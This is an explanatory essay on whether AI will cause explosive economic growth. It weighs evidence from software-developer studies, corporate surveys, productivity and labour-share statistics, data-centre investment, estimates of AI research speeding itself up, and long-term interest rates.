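| Can AI learn hard tasks, such as nursing and teaching? | Wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain | Copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up |
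| Will institutions let firms use it? | Adoption speeds up in regulated sectors such as health care | Adoption levels off in those sectors |
| Can AI automate research? | Patents per research dollar and success rates in drug trials rise | Research productivity keeps falling |

Shenk judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. Census Bureau data showed AI use below 10 per cent in most sectors, wage gaps had not narrowed, and scientific productivity had not begun to rise. He added that forecasts of explosive growth are about a trajectory, not about 2026.

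In the early years, wages are weak evidence for choosing between Korinek's forecast and Acemoglu's. Both expect machines to learn easy tasks before hard ones, so falling pay for copywriters and steady pay for nurses would fit either forecast. Patents are also a poor signal of productivity growth. Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research input rose over 45 years while productivity gains remained disappointing.

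The adoption test is better if one follows the trend rather than the level, because the level depends on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau long asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, which excluded firms that used it only for hiring. The survey also counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

### From lines of code to finished software

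Programmers adopted AI early, so bottlenecks should appear in software first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

Programmers save their work in sets of changes called commits. Colleagues review the changes and add them to the project, and eventually somebody publishes a new version, called a release. Developers who used every generation of AI tool made 180 per cent more commits, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

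The gain shrinks in this way if each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by U while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 · U^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to a σ of 0.25, and 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output. With these values, output at the next stage can't rise by more than 59 per cent, even with unlimited code. The "predicted" columns below come from applying the formula one stage at a time, starting from the measured rise in lines of code. "Autocomplete" tools suggest code as a person types, and "agents" write and edit code alongside the developer.

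| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents, measured | Agents, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | | 741% | |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The formula fits the autocomplete figures fairly well because Demirer and colleagues chose its two values to match them. If agents only wrote code, they would raise releases by 9 per cent, the same as autocomplete, because code would already be plentiful. The measured gain is 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain that agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests, so the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product.

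This study partly supports both sides. Its estimate of σ is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, which supports the economists' view that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But the growth forecasts depend more on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and in software, machines took over some of those tasks within about three years.

The gain could also shrink for reasons other than a bottleneck. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the counts of lines and files but not releases. Releases come later than code, and the main estimates cover only the first 30 weeks. Some developers may have adopted a tool because they were about to start a busy period. Even developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, were still making 23 per cent more commits than the comparison group months later.

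Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps did not rise on iPhones, on Android phones or in the Chrome browser. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

That may mean testing and design are still bottlenecks, or that users have no more attention to give. People may also have already written the most valuable apps, so that cheaper coding mainly adds ones that weren't worth writing before. In that case the problem is diminishing returns, and automating the remaining tasks wouldn't solve it. The app stores also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

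Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues' earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), found an even larger gap between use and output. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The tools were older than most of those in Demirer and colleagues' study, so the small gain is weak evidence about agents. But it shows that the share of work AI does is a bad guide to how much more work gets done.

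### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their monthly number of completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

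The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when she started using AI, then kept rising as she used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of 46 per cent to AI. Two stricter comparisons, which measure the average effect of adoption against developers who had not yet adopted AI, show gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these figures are too low because the effect grows with use.

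The company ran into a bottleneck at code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by automating the checks. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, though this measure would miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

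This supports Coey's argument that effort moves towards whatever is scarce. The shift took months rather than decades, but conditions were unusually favourable, because the company set no limit on spending for AI tools and already built AI products. Adoption there raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Most large organisations run on old systems, so that difference is some evidence for slow diffusion. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code, so the doubling does not show that productivity doubled.

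### More agents, but no wider effect on profits

Most of the evidence on the wider economy comes from surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share whose company was putting AI agents into wide use rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. At smaller companies it stayed at 22 per cent. The share of all respondents who said AI had raised their organisation's profits was unchanged at 37 per cent, although 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive.

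Slow diffusion would produce this pattern, but the profit question is a weak test of it. The question counts organisations with any gain, so the average gain could have doubled without changing the 37 per cent. Competition can also force companies to pass lower production costs on to customers, so productivity can rise without raising profits. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it an interest in finding that many companies have yet to benefit.

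*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is within the range of the economists' forecasts for current tools. Executives are probably much better at judging tools their firms have already bought than systems that don't yet exist.

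### Productivity, and growth from building AI

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth for the third quarter alone, which was 3.6 per cent at an annual rate. Since growth over the whole year was 2.1 per cent, the annual rate in the final quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 must have averaged only about 1.4 per cent. The 3.6 per cent figure is preliminary, and the bureau had just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

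Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is about what Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add. However, the faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released, and the slower one included the financial crisis, so the match may well be a coincidence.

These productivity statistics can rule out a growth explosion that has already started, but they can't confirm the lowest forecasts. Suppose that productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. An extra 10 points would then be obvious in the first year. Distinguishing an extra 0.7 points from chance would take about eight years of data, and distinguishing Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800.

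The Tribune also reports that workers' share of business output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus looked for a rising capital share as one sign of an approaching singularity, and in the task model it suggests that automation is outpacing the Baumol effect. But higher profit margins would also raise capital's share, and workers' share was falling long before generative AI.

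GDP also counts the construction of AI infrastructure, whether or not anyone benefits from using it. If companies spend $300 billion more on American data centres this year than last, that adds about one percentage point to growth in a $31 trillion economy. If half of the increase goes on imported chips, it adds only about half a point, because GDP excludes imports. To make the same contribution the following year, spending has to rise by a similar amount again. If spending stays level, it adds nothing to growth, even though companies are still building data centres.

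A building boom is therefore poor evidence that AI makes the economy more productive, even one as large as the roughly $5 trillion that the largest technology companies plan to invest by 2030. The boom does show that some investors expect large returns, and it tests the claim that energy and construction will hold AI back.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the software loop that some forecasters rely on is now strong enough to accelerate AI progress without more researchers or chips. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

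The calculation has three steps. First, AI companies' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Second, tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. Third, the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points lead to at least another tripling of research effort, which means each point must raise effort by roughly 15 per cent.

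One estimate of how much effort each point adds comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

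Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and the result depends on the estimates used. They took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold every year. With research effort still tripling, the higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough.

But the fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, where Cunningham works, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that is 2 to 4 per cent a point, below both thresholds. These figures are also averages over more than a year, and the effect of each extra point has probably been growing.

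Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither figure measures discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures an input to research, and lines of code exaggerate productivity gains the most. In Demirer and colleagues' study, developers with agents also wrote about eight times as much code, but they published only 20 per cent more releases.

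Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is directly relevant to whether human judgement will remain a bottleneck in research, though choosing well at one step is easier than running a whole project.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not raise GDP much. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They also mention that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is slight evidence for the regulatory objection, and it concerns computing power, which the loop may need.

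### What do interest rates imply?

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at financial markets instead. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

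A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent and γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent (1 + 1 × 2), and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent (1 + 1 × 30). Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 per cent in 2025, which suggests that their buyers were not counting on explosive growth.

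Investors could still have thought explosive growth quite possible. Suppose an investor sees a 10 per cent chance that explosive growth will make her so rich that the payout from a thirty-year bond is worth almost nothing to her. She will pay about 10 per cent less for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 30 per cent chance adds 1.2 points and a 50 per cent chance adds 2.3. Bond yields are good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but very weak evidence against Davidson's minimum of 10 per cent.

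The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. A programmer who thinks AI will take her job and enrich somebody else has a reason to save more, and more saving lowers interest rates. Investors may also be wrong about AI, or may not have thought about it. Government borrowing and central banks' decisions regularly move long-term yields by more than a third of a percentage point, so nobody could tell from the yield alone whether investors had already priced in a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth.
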